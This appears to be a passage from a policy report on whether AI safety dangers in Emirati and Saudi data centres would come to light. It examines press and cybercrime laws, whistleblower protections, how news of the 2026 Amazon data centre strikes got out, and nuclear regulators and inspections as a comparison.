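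The prospect of a long reign makes a ruler's promises more credible only if people know who will rule. King Salman took the throne in January 2015 and had three crown princes in his first two and a half years: his half-brother Muqrin, then his nephew Mohammed bin Nayef, then his son. People could no longer rely on Mohammed bin Nayef's promises after the king replaced him in June 2017, and the authorities detained him in 2020. Succession in Abu Dhabi has been much calmer. Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed had been running the country for years before he became president in 2022, and he named his son Khaled crown prince the following year. Even so, a promise that rests on one man's reputation may not hold after he dies.

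Abu Dhabi also needs foreign capital less than it might seem, since American AI companies go there to raise money. Saudi Arabia is more dependent on it, because Humain has been looking for outside investors. Neither country can do without American chips, so both have a strong reason to keep their promises to Washington for now. If China could sell them chips that were nearly as good, they might reconsider, much as Edward I did when Italian lenders arrived.

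The currency pegs have lasted under conditions that an AI safety promise lacks. Banks worldwide would notice a devaluation within minutes, and the damage would begin at home, so in the formula $p$ is 1 and $B$ is enormous. A skipped safety test is easy to hide, and most of the harm may fall abroad.

The UAE can make a promise harder to break by putting it in a federal law, which Abu Dhabi's ruler can't repeal without the agreement of four other rulers. If he wanted people to believe that the country would stop a dangerous model, he could have a federal law require it, cover G42 by name and give the cabinet no power to grant exemptions. The other rulers would find it hard to refuse him a repeal, since Abu Dhabi rescued Dubai with $10 billion in 2009. But he would still have to ask them, whereas a Saudi king can repeal his own laws alone.

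## Would a danger inside an Emirati or Saudi data centre become known?

A federal law that covered G42 by name would help only if somebody noticed when G42 broke it. Hidden dangers usually become known because a reporter investigates, an employee talks, or a campaign group keeps asking questions. People in the UAE and Saudi Arabia have gone to prison for each of these.

Both countries score very poorly for press freedom and civil liberties. Reporters Without Borders, a press freedom group, ranked Saudi Arabia 162nd and the UAE 164th out of 180 countries in its 2025 index. In the same year, the American research group Freedom House gave the UAE 18 points out of 100 for political rights and civil liberties, and Saudi Arabia 9. These scores rest partly on expert opinion and can't show whether a technical story about a data centre would get out. The countries' laws are a better guide.

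### What a reporter may publish

In September 2021, the same month as the stalled data protection law, the Emirati president issued a decree-law on online speech. Abu Dhabi's federal appeal court now has a circuit that tries cybercrimes, so the state can enforce a law when it wants to.

Under Article 52 of the United Arab Emirates' *Federal Decree-Law No. (34) of 2021 On Countering Rumors and Cybercrimes*, anyone who spreads false news online, or reports "contrary to what has been announced officially", faces at least a year in prison. The minimum rises to two years if the report turns public opinion against an authority or appears during an emergency. Article 25 allows up to five years for publishing something in order to damage the reputation of the state, its institutions or its public figures. Neither article makes truth a defence.

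Suppose the AI and Data Authority announces that a model trained in Abu Dhabi has passed its safety tests, and a reporter obtains results showing that it failed. On a plain reading of the law, publishing even an accurate story about the results would be a crime, because it would contradict an official announcement and lower the public's opinion of the Authority.

Saudi Arabia relies on vaguer laws. Article 6 of its Anti-Cybercrime Law of 2007 forbids online material that harms public order, with penalties of up to five years in prison and a fine of 3 million riyals ($800,000). According to *Criminalizing Truth*, a statement by the Committee to Protect Journalists and more than 20 other groups, the authorities have interpreted this to cover footage of missile strikes. The counter-terrorism law, first issued in 2014 and replaced in 2017, allows five to ten years in prison for portraying the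 king or crown prince in a way that brings religion or justice into disrepute. The crown prince chairs SDAIA and launched Humain as its chairman, so a story about negligence at either could easily be read as criticism of him.

Saudi authorities executed the columnist Turki al-Jasser in June 2025 after convicting him of treason and other charges, according to CPJ's *Press crackdowns in Gulf spike following Iran war, risk becoming permanent*. CPJ also counted at least ten journalists in Saudi prisons at the end of 2024.

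No Emirati or Saudi outlet appears to have investigated whether a local data centre is secure or a local model is safe, although newspapers in both countries write about AI all the time. Emirati papers published the agenda of the AI council's October meeting and the details of OpenAI's agreements. Outsiders would know much less without these reports, but they covered things the government wanted people to know.

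### What an engineer may disclose

An engineer at the site would probably know about a problem long before any reporter. Here the Emirati cybercrime law is more severe, and more precise, than it is about news:

| Act, if done without permission | Article | Minimum prison term |
|---|---|---|
| Leaking a government entity's confidential data | 7 | 7 years, or 10 if it harms the country |
| Receiving and keeping that data, knowing that someone obtained it illegally | 7 | 3 years |
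| Leaking a company's confidential data | 8 | 5 years |
| Giving any organisation unauthorised information that would harm the state's interests or reputation | 22 | 3 years |
| Disclosing a secret learned at work | 45 | 6 months |

Two of these offences carry "temporary imprisonment", which normally means three to fifteen years under the Emirati penal code. The offence of receiving data covers a journalist who accepts leaked files as well as the engineer who sends them.

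The law treats a company as a government entity if federal or local bodies hold at least 25% of its capital. ADNOC qualifies and MGX probably does. G42's full list of shareholders isn't public, so outsiders can't be sure whether it qualifies, but Article 8 would protect its secrets either way. The law has no exception for disclosures in the public interest. At the attorney general's request, a court can spare an offender who gives the authorities information about crimes under the same law, but this doesn't help an engineer who warns the public.

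The law could still apply to an engineer who flew to London before calling a reporter. Article 69 extends it to acts abroad that affect the UAE's interests or involve a government entity's systems. It also covers offenders who are later found in the country, and many people pass through Dubai's airport.

Other governments may also hand people over to the UAE. At the end of 2024 the Egyptian poet Abdulrahman al-Qaradawi recorded a video in Damascus that criticised several Arab governments, including the Emirati one. Lebanon extradited him to the UAE on 8 January 2025. On 27 August 2026 the cybercrime circuit in Abu Dhabi sentenced him to ten years in prison and a fine of 200,000 dirhams (about $54,000) over online statements, according to *Poet Abdulrahman Yusuf Al-Qaradawi released by presidential pardon* (Stockwood, 2026). The president had pardoned him by 4 September, but an engineer thinking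 about speaking out can hardly count on a pardon.

The UAE has no general federal law that protects whistleblowers at work, but a 2020 federal law protects witnesses and informants in criminal cases. The two financial free zones have their own rules, which mainly protect people who report financial crime or breaches of zone law to the company, its auditor, a regulator or the police. Neither zone protects someone who goes to a newspaper, and the AI campus is outside both.

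### The Saudi whistleblower law

Saudi Arabia has done more on paper. A royal decree of February 2024, in force since that June, protects people who report crimes, along with witnesses, experts and victims. *Saudi Arabia Adopts a Law on Protection of Whistleblowers*, by Gorbacheva and Ozhereleva, describes the law's terms. An employer may not dismiss, discipline or sue a whistleblower for making a report, and if it takes any of these steps, it must prove that it had another reason. Protection extends to relatives and can include guards, a new home and help finding another job. Retaliation can bring six months in prison. A company whose staff threaten or bribe a whistleblower on its behalf can be fined up to 5 million riyals and lose access to public contracts for five years.

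The government launched the protection programme in June 2026. The committee that runs it has members from the prosecution service, the interior ministry, the anti-corruption authority and the Presidency of State Security, according to Zawya. Courts can now hear some witnesses out of sight of the defendant.

Saudi Arabia's whistleblower law might work well for an accountant who discovers bribes at Humain, but it would do much less for an engineer who discovers a dangerous model. The law covers only "major crimes warranting arrest", such as corruption, forgery and serious violence, and the country has no general rule protecting whistleblowers in employment, according to Clyde & Co's *KSA Protection for Whistleblowers reporting potential criminal offences* (2025). No Saudi law makes it a crime to train a model that can attack power grids, or to skip testing one, so the whistleblower law would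 not cover the engineer's report unless somebody had also committed fraud or another serious crime.

Clyde & Co lists prosecutors and other competent authorities as recipients of reports, and doesn't mention newspapers or foreign regulators. Other countries' whistleblower laws often leave them out too, but a Saudi engineer has few other options if the prosecutors do nothing. State Security, which helps run the programme, also handles cases against dissidents, so a nervous employee might not want to be in its records.

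Anyone who makes a report in bad faith or with gross negligence loses protection from prosecution and may have to repay the full cost of that protection. An honest mistake should be safe. But early signs of danger in a model are often ambiguous, and an engineer with financial obligations may decide to wait before reporting an odd test result.

### Foreign staff

Many of these engineers would be foreigners, whose residence permits normally depend on their jobs. In the UAE, someone who loses a job has between one and six months, depending on the permit, to find another or leave. An employer can therefore discourage engineers from reporting a danger without threatening them with prison, because dismissal may also mean taking their children out of school and moving to another country.

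The most senior staff have more protection. The UAE gives some skilled professionals ten-year "golden visas" that don't depend on an employer, and Saudi Arabia sells and awards a similar premium residency. A leading AI researcher could probably quit and stay in the country, but a cooling technician could not. Either government can still cancel a permit or ban someone from leaving.

Foreigners have one advantage over citizens, since they can go home and talk there. An Emirati or Saudi engineer who left the country to talk would be in exile and might have family at risk. Dual nationals are in between. In 2021 the Saudi authorities arrested Saad Almadi, a Saudi-American who lived in Florida, when he visited Riyadh. A court sentenced him to 16 years over 14 tweets he had posted in the United States, though he left prison in 2023.

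### Who would take up the case?

In a country with free associations, the engineer could also go to a trade union, a professional body or a campaign group, which can hire lawyers and keep a source anonymous. The UAE does not allow trade unions. Saudi Arabia allows workers' committees in large companies but no independent unions. Both countries require associations to get a government licence, and Emirati law bars licensed associations from politics.

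Even gathering evidence is risky. Article 47 of the Emirati cybercrime law makes it a crime to run an online survey without a permit, so a group that sent data centre staff a questionnaire about safety without one could face prison or a fine of up to 500,000 dirhams. If the group intended to harm the country's interests, prison would be mandatory.

People who started independent groups anyway have mostly ended up in jail or abroad. In 2013 a Saudi court dissolved the kingdom's best-known human rights association and sent two of its founders to prison for ten and eleven years. In the UAE, Ahmed Mansoor, a campaigner repeatedly targeted with spyware, received 15 years in a 2024 mass trial, on top of an earlier ten-year sentence. According to Stockwood, 67 people received heavy sentences in that trial.

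None of these people was campaigning about AI, and a government might well tolerate a polite group of engineers who worried about model safety and never criticised anyone powerful. But the owners of the Gulf's data centres are powerful, and the group's work would soon require it to criticise one of them.

### Two data centres on fire

The best test so far of how news gets out of a Gulf data centre came at the start of the war with Iran. At about 4:30 p.m. local time on 1 March 2026, something hit a data centre in the UAE run by Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services. The company said on its outage page for customers that "objects" had struck the building, "creating sparks and fire", and that firefighters had cut the power. 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai* reports that when asked whether Iran was responsible, Amazon didn't confirm it and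 referred the reporters to the same page.

People could guess what the objects were, since Iran was firing hundreds of drones and missiles at the country. In a post at 4:19 p.m. Pacific time on 2 March, reproduced in w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes* (2026), Amazon confirmed that drones had directly struck two facilities in the UAE and that another had damaged a site in Bahrain. Two of the company's three Emirati zones (separate groups of data centres) were badly impaired. The confirmation came nearly 36 hours after the first report of trouble, according to The Stack.

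Amazon disclosed little else. DefenseScoop's *Commercial data centers emerge as targets in modern warfare* reports that a spokesperson did not directly answer questions about whether anyone had been hurt or whether the sites handled work for the US government. Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank, one of the affected customers, told people that its app was down because of a regional IT disruption, and did not name Amazon.

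No public evidence shows that Emirati officials asked Amazon to say "objects". Companies often take a day to find out what happened to a building they can't safely enter, and Amazon may not have wanted Iran to know it had hit its target. Amazon is also secretive in peacetime. *Iran's revenge* (Chan, 2026) notes that the company doesn't usually disclose how many data centres it has.

The authorities were much stricter with everyone else. On 3 March the UAE's state security department forbade residents to photograph or publish unconfirmed material. By 8 April the authorities had announced the arrest of at least 375 people, according to Amnesty International's *Gulf States* (2026). They accused some of posting fabricated videos and others of posting real ones. On one day Abu Dhabi police announced 109 arrests and said such posts could "incite public opinion and spread rumors", according to AFP's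 *Abu Dhabi police arrest over 100 for filming, posting 'misleading' info* (2026). Amnesty International also cites reports of police going door to door to inspect phones in areas that drones had hit.

The arrests also curbed professional reporting. After state media reported the arrest of a photojournalist on 17 March, some global news agencies stopped publishing original pictures of the damage, according to Semafor's *Gulf media crackdown sanitizes images of the war* (2026). Pictures of half-empty malls and beaches also disappeared, although they would probably have been little help to Iran in aiming its attacks.

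Saudi Arabia announced no arrests of this kind, but Amnesty International found that the authorities had detained at least three foreigners over posts about the war. After a strike on a petrochemical complex, a worker shared photos of the impact, then deleted them almost at once out of fear. As he left his dormitory, officials searched his phone and his colleagues' phones to check that nothing had got out. An engineer at a Humain data centre might expect the same after an accident there.

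Both governments also asked Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, to restrict accounts. In March the UAE asked it to restrict 18 accounts. Meta found that the posts broke none of its rules but restricted the accounts anyway. In April Meta reported a Saudi request covering 144 accounts and pages, which it also complied with.

Better information about the Amazon sites came from the United States. On 3 April a newsletter published parts of a leaked internal memo. According to the memo, one zone in Dubai and one in Bahrain were "hard down" and were expected to stay unavailable for an extended period (Kantrowitz (2026), in *Iran Strikes Leave Amazon Availability Zones “Hard Down” in Bahrain and Dubai*). In mid-September Amazon told customers that it could not restore data held only in one of the Emirati zones (Haranas (2026), in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*).

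The world found out what had happened, mostly within two days, because customers across the region lost service and Amazon had to tell them something. A dangerous model would cause no outage to alert customers. It might run perfectly while a thief copied its weights or its owner skipped a safety test.

### How much of this was about the war?

A UAE foreign ministry official told Semafor that journalists "work and publish freely in accordance with applicable laws and regulations". The official said that filming requires a permit, especially at sensitive sites, and that such measures are standard when security is tight.

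This is a reasonable argument in wartime. CPJ, a critic of Gulf censorship, accepts that videos of explosions can help an attacker correct its aim, and notes that Israel and Ukraine also restrict filming. A government under attack from hundreds of drones has good reason to hide which ones hit. It would be unfair to assume that Abu Dhabi would arrest 375 people over an ordinary data-centre fire.

But the main obstacles predate the war. The cybercrime law had already been in force for four years, and most of its articles apply whether or not there is an emergency. The offences of leaking a company's data and disclosing a work secret do not depend on the war either. A court convicted al-Qaradawi over statements from before the war. CPJ also warns that emergency rules tend to stay in place, and gives Saudi Arabia's 2014 counter-terrorism law as an example.

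A serious AI incident might also resemble a war more than an ordinary fire. If testers in Abu Dhabi found that a model could take down an electricity grid, officials could honestly call the finding a national security secret, and the reasons they gave in March would apply again. The wartime case is therefore a fairly good guide to how the UAE would treat the stories that matter most to foreigners, though a poor guide to how it would treat one about, say, a data centre's water use.

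### Why oil makes newspapers less useful to a ruler

Some autocrats allow a fairly free press, as some allow lawsuits against officials, to learn which officials are lazy or corrupt and should be dismissed. But the same newspapers also tell citizens how bad the government is, which might help them unite against the ruler. Georgy Egorov, Sergei Guriev and Konstantin Sonin describe this trade-off between better officials and a higher risk of losing power in *Why Resource-Poor Dictators Allow Freer Media* (2009).

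Oil changes the balance. A ruler who lives on taxes needs a healthy economy, and so he needs competent officials. A ruler who lives on oil can afford worse ones, and he has more to lose if he falls. In a simplified version of the argument, he allows a free press when

$$V > q \times W$$

where $V$ is what he gains from better officials, $q$ is the extra risk of losing power, and $W$ is what staying in power is worth to him.

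Suppose, with invented numbers, that a free press would bring a ruler $5 billion through better government but raise his chance of overthrow by 2 percentage points. If power is worth $100 billion to him, the press costs him an expected $2 billion and he allows it. If oil makes power worth $1 trillion, the expected cost is $20 billion and he closes the newspapers. Oil would probably also lower $V$, which would strengthen the effect.

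Egorov, Guriev and Sonin tested this by using Freedom House's press freedom scores to compare each of many countries with itself over several years, which ruled out lasting differences in culture or history as the cause. They also controlled for income, democracy and the size of the country and its government. Media freedom was lower when a country had more oil, and the link was strongest in non-democracies. This can't prove that rulers reason as the model assumes, but the UAE and Saudi Arabia fit the pattern about as well as any country could.

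By this argument, a danger may be more likely to become known as oil income falls, because both rulers will depend more on competent officials and an honest press should become more useful to them. But rents from data centres might delay this if, like oil money, they reach the rulers without much help from the rest of the economy.

### What happens to numbers that nobody can check

Without a free press, outsiders have to rely more on official figures, and there is good evidence that autocracies inflate theirs. Luis Martínez, an economist at the University of Chicago, found a clever way to measure this in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (2022). Growing economies give off more light at night, and satellites can record the light without asking anybody. Martínez compared the light with reported GDP in 184 countries from 1992 to 2013. In essence he estimated

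$$\text{reported growth} = (a + b \times \text{autocracy}) \times \text{growth in light}$$

If all governments were equally honest, the same increase in light should go with about the same reported growth everywhere, and $b$ should be close to zero. Martínez found that $b$ was well above zero. He estimated that autocracies overstate their yearly growth by about 35%, so an autocracy that really grew by 2% would report about 2.7%.

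The gap remained when Martínez tested many innocent explanations, such as autocracies' economies giving off less light for their size. It was also larger where lying was easier or more useful. For instance, it was absent while poor countries could still qualify for a type of World Bank aid reserved for the poorest, and it appeared once they no longer could.

The 35% is an average for autocracies, not an estimate for the UAE or Saudi Arabia, where oil prices move GDP in ways that night-time light doesn't reflect. Outsiders can at least compare reported GDP with night-time light. They would have no equivalent check if a regulator in Riyadh announced that every model in the kingdom had passed its tests.

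Satellites can at least show buildings, but the March attacks revealed how fragile this check is. Planet Labs, an American company whose satellites photograph most of the world's land every day, began delaying its pictures of the Gulf on 6 March. CJR's *Blind Spots* (2026) reports that on 4 April, after the US government asked satellite companies to withhold new pictures, Planet Labs stopped releasing them indefinitely, except case by case. Reporters turned to European satellites and Iranian pictures. Using these and older Planet Labs images, *The Washington Post* found damage to 217 structures at 15 American military sites, far more than anyone had publicly acknowledged.

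The American government had evidently been keeping quiet too, but the *Post* could publish its findings in Washington without anyone going to prison.

### Could the ruler find out privately?

Defenders of the monarchies can answer that the ruler has ways to learn of a danger without newspapers. Sheikh Tahnoon is both national security adviser and chairman of G42, so he receives information from the security services and the company. The Saudi whistleblower programme lets people report crimes to the state confidentially. Both governments have extensive surveillance, and data centres keep detailed records of what runs on them. A ruler who wanted to know about a dangerous model might well hear of it sooner than an American president would.

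But private channels can be easier to corrupt than newspapers. In a 2006 version of their paper, Egorov, Guriev and Sonin pointed out that a secret service can collude with the officials it watches, and that preventing this is expensive. Newspaper reporters have rivals at other newspapers, so it is harder to buy everyone's silence.

After the SARS epidemic of 2003, China built a private system that let hospitals report unusual infections straight to the national authorities by computer, so that local officials couldn't hide an outbreak. When a new pneumonia appeared in Wuhan in December 2019, local health officials kept control of the reports, and the system did not give the early warning it was designed for. Meanwhile the police reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned his colleagues in a private chat. The national government wanted to know about outbreaks, but people in Wuhan were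 afraid to send bad news.

Surveillance can make a danger harder to discover. Engineers who think somebody reads their messages will put fewer doubts in writing, and the ruler's records will then look reassuring because those doubts are missing.

Foreigners benefit if private reporting works and the ruler acts on it. A hospital in Manila is safer when Abu Dhabi quietly fixes a model, even if the hospital never hears about it. But if the ruler accepts the risk, or keeps the model for his own security services, secret reports only make him better informed. Outsiders can't tell which has happened, so a private channel may improve oversight without making it more credible.

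### What the American researchers could do

For comparison, several people at American AI companies fell out with their employers over safety in the autumn of 2026. The Associated Press reported the most contentious case in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026). On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for a "breach of trust", saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. They dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. He said talking to METR was his job. OpenAI says the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out.

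Others left by choice. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (September 2026). David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, quit and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (October 2026).

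American law didn't save anyone's job. The US constitution protects speech against the government but not against a private employer. A California law that took effect in January 2026 bars large AI developers from punishing safety staff who report catastrophic risks to the company or the authorities, but it doesn't protect leaks to the press. Leaking classified information is a crime in the United States, and stealing trade secrets can be. The three researchers also wrote that they feared the company's messages about their dismissal had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

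Even so, all of them could tell the public their side, and newspapers could print it next to OpenAI's. OpenAI is due to operate the Abu Dhabi campus with Oracle, so it may soon have technical staff in the UAE. If these people had worked in Abu Dhabi or Riyadh, the same steps would have carried very different risks:

| Step | United States | Abu Dhabi | Riyadh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resigning in protest | Lawful | Lawful, but a foreigner may have to leave | Lawful, but a foreigner may have to leave |
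| Warning that AI could cause human extinction | Lawful | Probably lawful if it names nobody local | Probably lawful if it names nobody local |
| Publicly calling an employer reckless | Lawful; a false claim may bring a lawsuit | Possibly a crime (online insult, Article 43) | Possibly a crime (online defamation) |
| Sharing confidential findings with an outside tester, where permission is in dispute | Can cost someone the job and bring a lawsuit, or charges in serious cases | At least five years if a court finds there was no permission (Article 8) | Can cost someone the job; possibly a crime if the findings are state secrets |
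| Publishing a letter that also criticises the regulator | Lawful | Possibly a crime (Articles 25 and 52) | Possibly a crime (public order or counter-terrorism law) |

Prosecutors in either country might ignore most of these acts, especially by an American whose arrest would annoy the US government. No AI researcher is publicly known to have faced charges there for speaking about safety. But the engineer couldn't be sure that a prosecutor would ignore them, and the penalty could be severe. OpenAI and Korbak, for example, disagree about what he was allowed to tell METR, an outside tester. That disagreement ended in a dismissal and a public quarrel in San Francisco, but a court in Abu Dhabi that took the company's side would have to consider a prison sentence of at least five years.

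Where the developer keeps its staff therefore matters a great deal. In the invented case of Northlight, the testers who found that the model could attack power grids might well be in California, and one of them could resign and call a reporter, much as somebody at Amazon let the memo about the Dubai zone get out. That is probably the public's best chance of learning about a dangerous model on the Abu Dhabi campus, and Emirati law does nothing to provide it. It wouldn't help if the problem was on the host's side. A G42 technician who saw someone copying Northlight's model at night, or who knew that a security inspection had never taken place, would have to choose between telling the boss and risking prison by going public.

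## Have these monarchies built regulators that outsiders trust?

In some industries, outsiders can check for themselves instead of relying on insiders to report problems. Foreign inspectors visit the UAE's nuclear reactors, foreign examiners assess its controls on money laundering, and a UN agency audits how both countries oversee their airlines. Both governments had to convince foreigners that their oversight in these fields worked long before anyone asked them about AI, and the results were mixed.

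### The reactor that waited for its licence

The UAE published a nuclear power policy in April 2008, and by the end of 2009 it had a nuclear law, a regulator, an owner for the plant and a builder. The International Atomic Energy Agency's (IAEA) *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Mission to the United Arab Emirates* (2011) gives the dates. A decree-law of 23 September 2009 created the Federal Authority for Nuclear Regulation (FANR). On 23 December the president, acting as ruler of Abu Dhabi, founded the state-owned Emirates Nuclear Energy Corporation (ENEC). Four days later ENEC chose a team led by the Korean power company KEPCO to build four reactors at Barakah, on the Gulf coast.

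In 2009 the UAE also signed a "123 agreement" with the United States, named after the section of the Atomic Energy Act that requires one before American companies can export reactors or fuel to a country. The agreement ruled out uranium enrichment, as NucNet notes. It also ruled out reprocessing spent fuel and committed the UAE to adopting the IAEA's Additional Protocol, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S.-Saudi Deal Said to Loosen Nonproliferation Vows*. Enrichment and reprocessing can both produce material for a bomb. American officials came to call this package of commitments the "gold standard".

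The Additional Protocol matters because it helps inspectors find nuclear activity that a government has not declared. Under a standard safeguards agreement, inspectors routinely visit places where the government has declared nuclear material. Iraq and North Korea showed in the early 1990s that a government could hide nuclear work by not declaring it. The protocol, finished in 1997, lets inspectors visit uranium mines, research laboratories and centrifuge workshops, ask to see undeclared sites, and take environmental samples over wide areas, according to the Arms Control Association (2026), an American group that campaigns against the spread of nuclear weapons. The association counts 144 states with a protocol in force.

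So the Emirati promise rested on more than the ruler's word. The UAE also wrote the ban on enrichment and reprocessing into its own nuclear law. A president with enough support from the other rulers could repeal that law, but he would still be breaking an agreement with the country that had approved the exports.

FANR's hardest test was the first reactor, which was due to start in 2017. In May, ENEC postponed the start because Nawah, the company that would run the plant, was not ready. The energy minister said in September that the reactor would definitely operate in 2018. But in January 2018 FANR's Swedish director general, Christer Viktorsson, told reporters that he could not yet license Nawah or say when he would, according to Arab News' *UAE nuclear plant operator not ready to get license yet* (2018). The machinery was almost ready, but the organisation, which Viktorsson called more important,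 was not.

Construction of the first reactor at Barakah, a plant that Nuclear Engineering International priced at $24.4 billion, ended in March 2018. A year later, Viktorsson was "not yet ready to issue the operating licence" (World Nuclear News' *FANR in final stages of Barakah licensing process*). The finished reactor had sat idle for nearly two years when FANR issued the licence in February 2020. FANR had read a 14,000-page application, carried out more than 185 inspections and asked for extra information about 2,000 times (World Nuclear News' *Barakah 1 receives operating licence*).

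Viktorsson told the press that a state-owned project would have to wait, contradicting a promise a minister had made a few months earlier, and he kept his job. No AI regulator in either country has done anything comparable.

FANR met little resistance, though. Nawah, which ENEC owns jointly with KEPCO, agreed that it was not ready and delayed the schedule again after its own review in 2018. An IAEA team that visited that year also found that the operator still had work to do. FANR would have faced a tougher test if Nawah had insisted on starting and the ruler had backed it. The ruler also had strong reason to be patient, because a nuclear accident on the Gulf coast could contaminate the seawater that his country desalinates to drink. Olson's argument that rulers protect their own property is strongest in cases like this, where most of the damage would be in the ruler's own country.

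### What the foreign reviewers found

Under its founding law, FANR has the same "financial and administrative independence" as the data office that never opened, but the rest of the law is better. Inspectors may enter a site at any time, and the operator must hand over whatever information FANR needs, even trade secrets. Board members may not take part, directly or indirectly, in any activity that FANR regulates.

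In December 2011 the IAEA sent thirteen safety experts from twelve countries, with some of its own staff, to spend ten days examining FANR, the UAE's nuclear regulator. They read the laws, watched inspections and interviewed people at FANR and at ENEC, the state nuclear energy company. FANR's managers gave them evidence that safety would come first even if it delayed the reactors. The team concluded that FANR's "effective independence" was "high and satisfactory". This was a prediction, since FANR did not yet have a finished reactor to delay, and the later delay supports it.

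The team also found gaps. A company that FANR turned down could appeal only to FANR's own board, and the team "could not verify any opportunity to appeal to a court". It found no provision for appeals by anyone else affected. FANR's chairman reports once a year to the minister of presidential affairs. The team wasn't concerned about this because that ministry doesn't run energy policy, but the minister at the time was Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed, the president's brother.

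By the time a team returned in early 2015, the UAE had dealt with 43 of the 48 findings, according to the IAEA (2015). One remaining task was to set up a system of administrative penalties and fines to strengthen FANR's enforcement powers. In June 2026, FANR's board heard about progress on a new regulation covering corrective actions and fines, according to Gulf Today (2026). The regulation may replace an earlier scheme, but the UAE can issue a law in a week and was still working on fines eleven years after the team's visit.

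The IAEA describes these missions as "peer reviews, not inspections or audits", and they take place at the host's request. A government that disliked the results could stop inviting the reviewers. The UAE has kept inviting them, and it let the IAEA publish the 2011 report, including its criticisms. Another IAEA team found in 2022 that Barakah's operator had fully addressed the findings of a 2017 review of operational safety (World Nuclear News' *IAEA finds operational safety enhanced at UAE plant*).

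The inspectors who check that nobody diverts nuclear material come under binding agreements, whether or not the host wants them. After years of these intrusive checks, the IAEA drew the "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material in the UAE remained in peaceful use. It now inspects less often, according to Dubai Eye's *UAE nuclear facilities used for "peaceful purposes," report concludes*. Foreign regulators also treat FANR, the UAE's nuclear regulator, as a peer. *Delving into regulation of nuclear industry AI at World Government Summit*, from Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, names FANR as a participant, alongside the American and Canadian regulators, in joint trials of how to regulate AI in nuclear plants.

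Emirati residents learn much less than the IAEA does. After an incident at Barakah in 2026, the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, visited the plant and praised the UAE's "transparent" response. In its account of FANR's June board meeting, carried by Gulf Today, the state news agency repeated the praise but did not say what the incident was.

### Saudi Arabia and the inspectors

Saudi Arabia has signed the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but for years it had very light inspections under a small quantities protocol, which the IAEA offers to countries with hardly any nuclear material. The protocol holds most of the usual inspection procedures "in abeyance", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Prospects for U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Energy Cooperation*. This arrangement was legal and at first reasonable, but it became less so once an Argentine company started work on a research reactor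 in the kingdom. The Arms Control Association reports that the Saudi government was slow to change the arrangement despite repeated IAEA requests.

Saudi Arabia gave up its Small Quantities Protocol in 2024, so regular safeguards now apply to its declared sites. It still has no Additional Protocol, which worries other governments more than it would elsewhere because Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman said in 2018 that if Iran developed a nuclear bomb, "we will follow suit as soon as possible".

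The Arms Control Association, which is not sympathetic to the kingdom, finds no evidence that Saudi Arabia has broken its treaty obligations. But Western officials told reporters in 2020 that China had helped it build a plant for processing uranium ore. Saudi officials denied this and declined to comment on reports of another undeclared site near al-Uyaynah. IAEA inspectors could request access to such a site in the UAE, but in Saudi Arabia the agency would have to demand a special inspection, a power it has almost never used.

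Saudi Arabia set up a nuclear regulator, the Nuclear and Radiological Regulatory Commission, in 2018. The commission has no power station to license yet, so nobody knows whether it would make a state-owned company wait for approval.

Washington spent more than a decade negotiating a 123 agreement with Riyadh, and for most of that time it insisted on the Additional Protocol. Marco Rubio, as a senator, co-wrote a bill to require it. In July 2026 the Trump administration, with Rubio as secretary of state, signed without it. In its place came a bilateral safeguards agreement, which the IAEA would carry out:

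| | Additional Protocol (UAE) | US-Saudi bilateral agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Sites it applies to | The whole country | Sites of US-Saudi cooperation |
| Short-notice visits | Yes | Yes, with 24 hours' notice, or two if inspectors are already there |
| Access to undeclared sites | Yes, on request | No |
| Uranium mines and mills | Yes | No |
| Wide-area environmental sampling | Yes | No |

The last three Saudi entries are based on a November 2026 brief from the Arms Control Association, which urges the Senate to reject the deal. But *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026), a more neutral analysis from the Arab Gulf States Institute, also says that the extra checks would not cover Saudi nuclear facilities outside the deal.

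The agreement could also lead to enrichment in Saudi Arabia. A two-year joint study will examine whether enrichment there makes commercial sense. If the study finds that it does not, Saudi Arabia could still pursue enrichment alone or with another partner after ten years, according to *Wall Street Journal* reporting cited in *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal* (Davenport, 2026). Two side letters remain classified.

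The US energy secretary, Chris Wright, said the US-Saudi nuclear deal upholds the highest standards of safety and nonproliferation. U.S. Department of Energy's *United States and Saudi Arabia Reach Historic Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026) describes a partnership that will last decades and be worth many billions of dollars. Wright's claim is hard to reconcile with the UAE's terms. A better defence is that Russian and Chinese companies were also bidding to build Saudi reactors, and that some American involvement is better than none.

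As of early December 2026, the agreement was not yet in force. President Trump has said it depends on Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords, under which the UAE and others recognised Israel, though the agreement's text contains no such condition. Two Democratic senators expected a vote within days on a resolution to block it (Zengerle, 2026, *US senators expect vote soon on bid to block Saudi nuclear pact*), but the resolution was unlikely to pass both chambers. AGSI expected the agreement to take effect later that month.

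The two monarchies agreed to different inspections partly because they wanted different things and partly because the United States asked for less in the later deal, with Saudi Arabia. The UAE could also get looser inspections, because its agreement promises it terms no less favourable than those of any other Middle Eastern country without nuclear weapons. If the Saudi deal takes effect, Abu Dhabi can ask Washington to discuss changing the Emirati agreement.

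### Two years on the grey list

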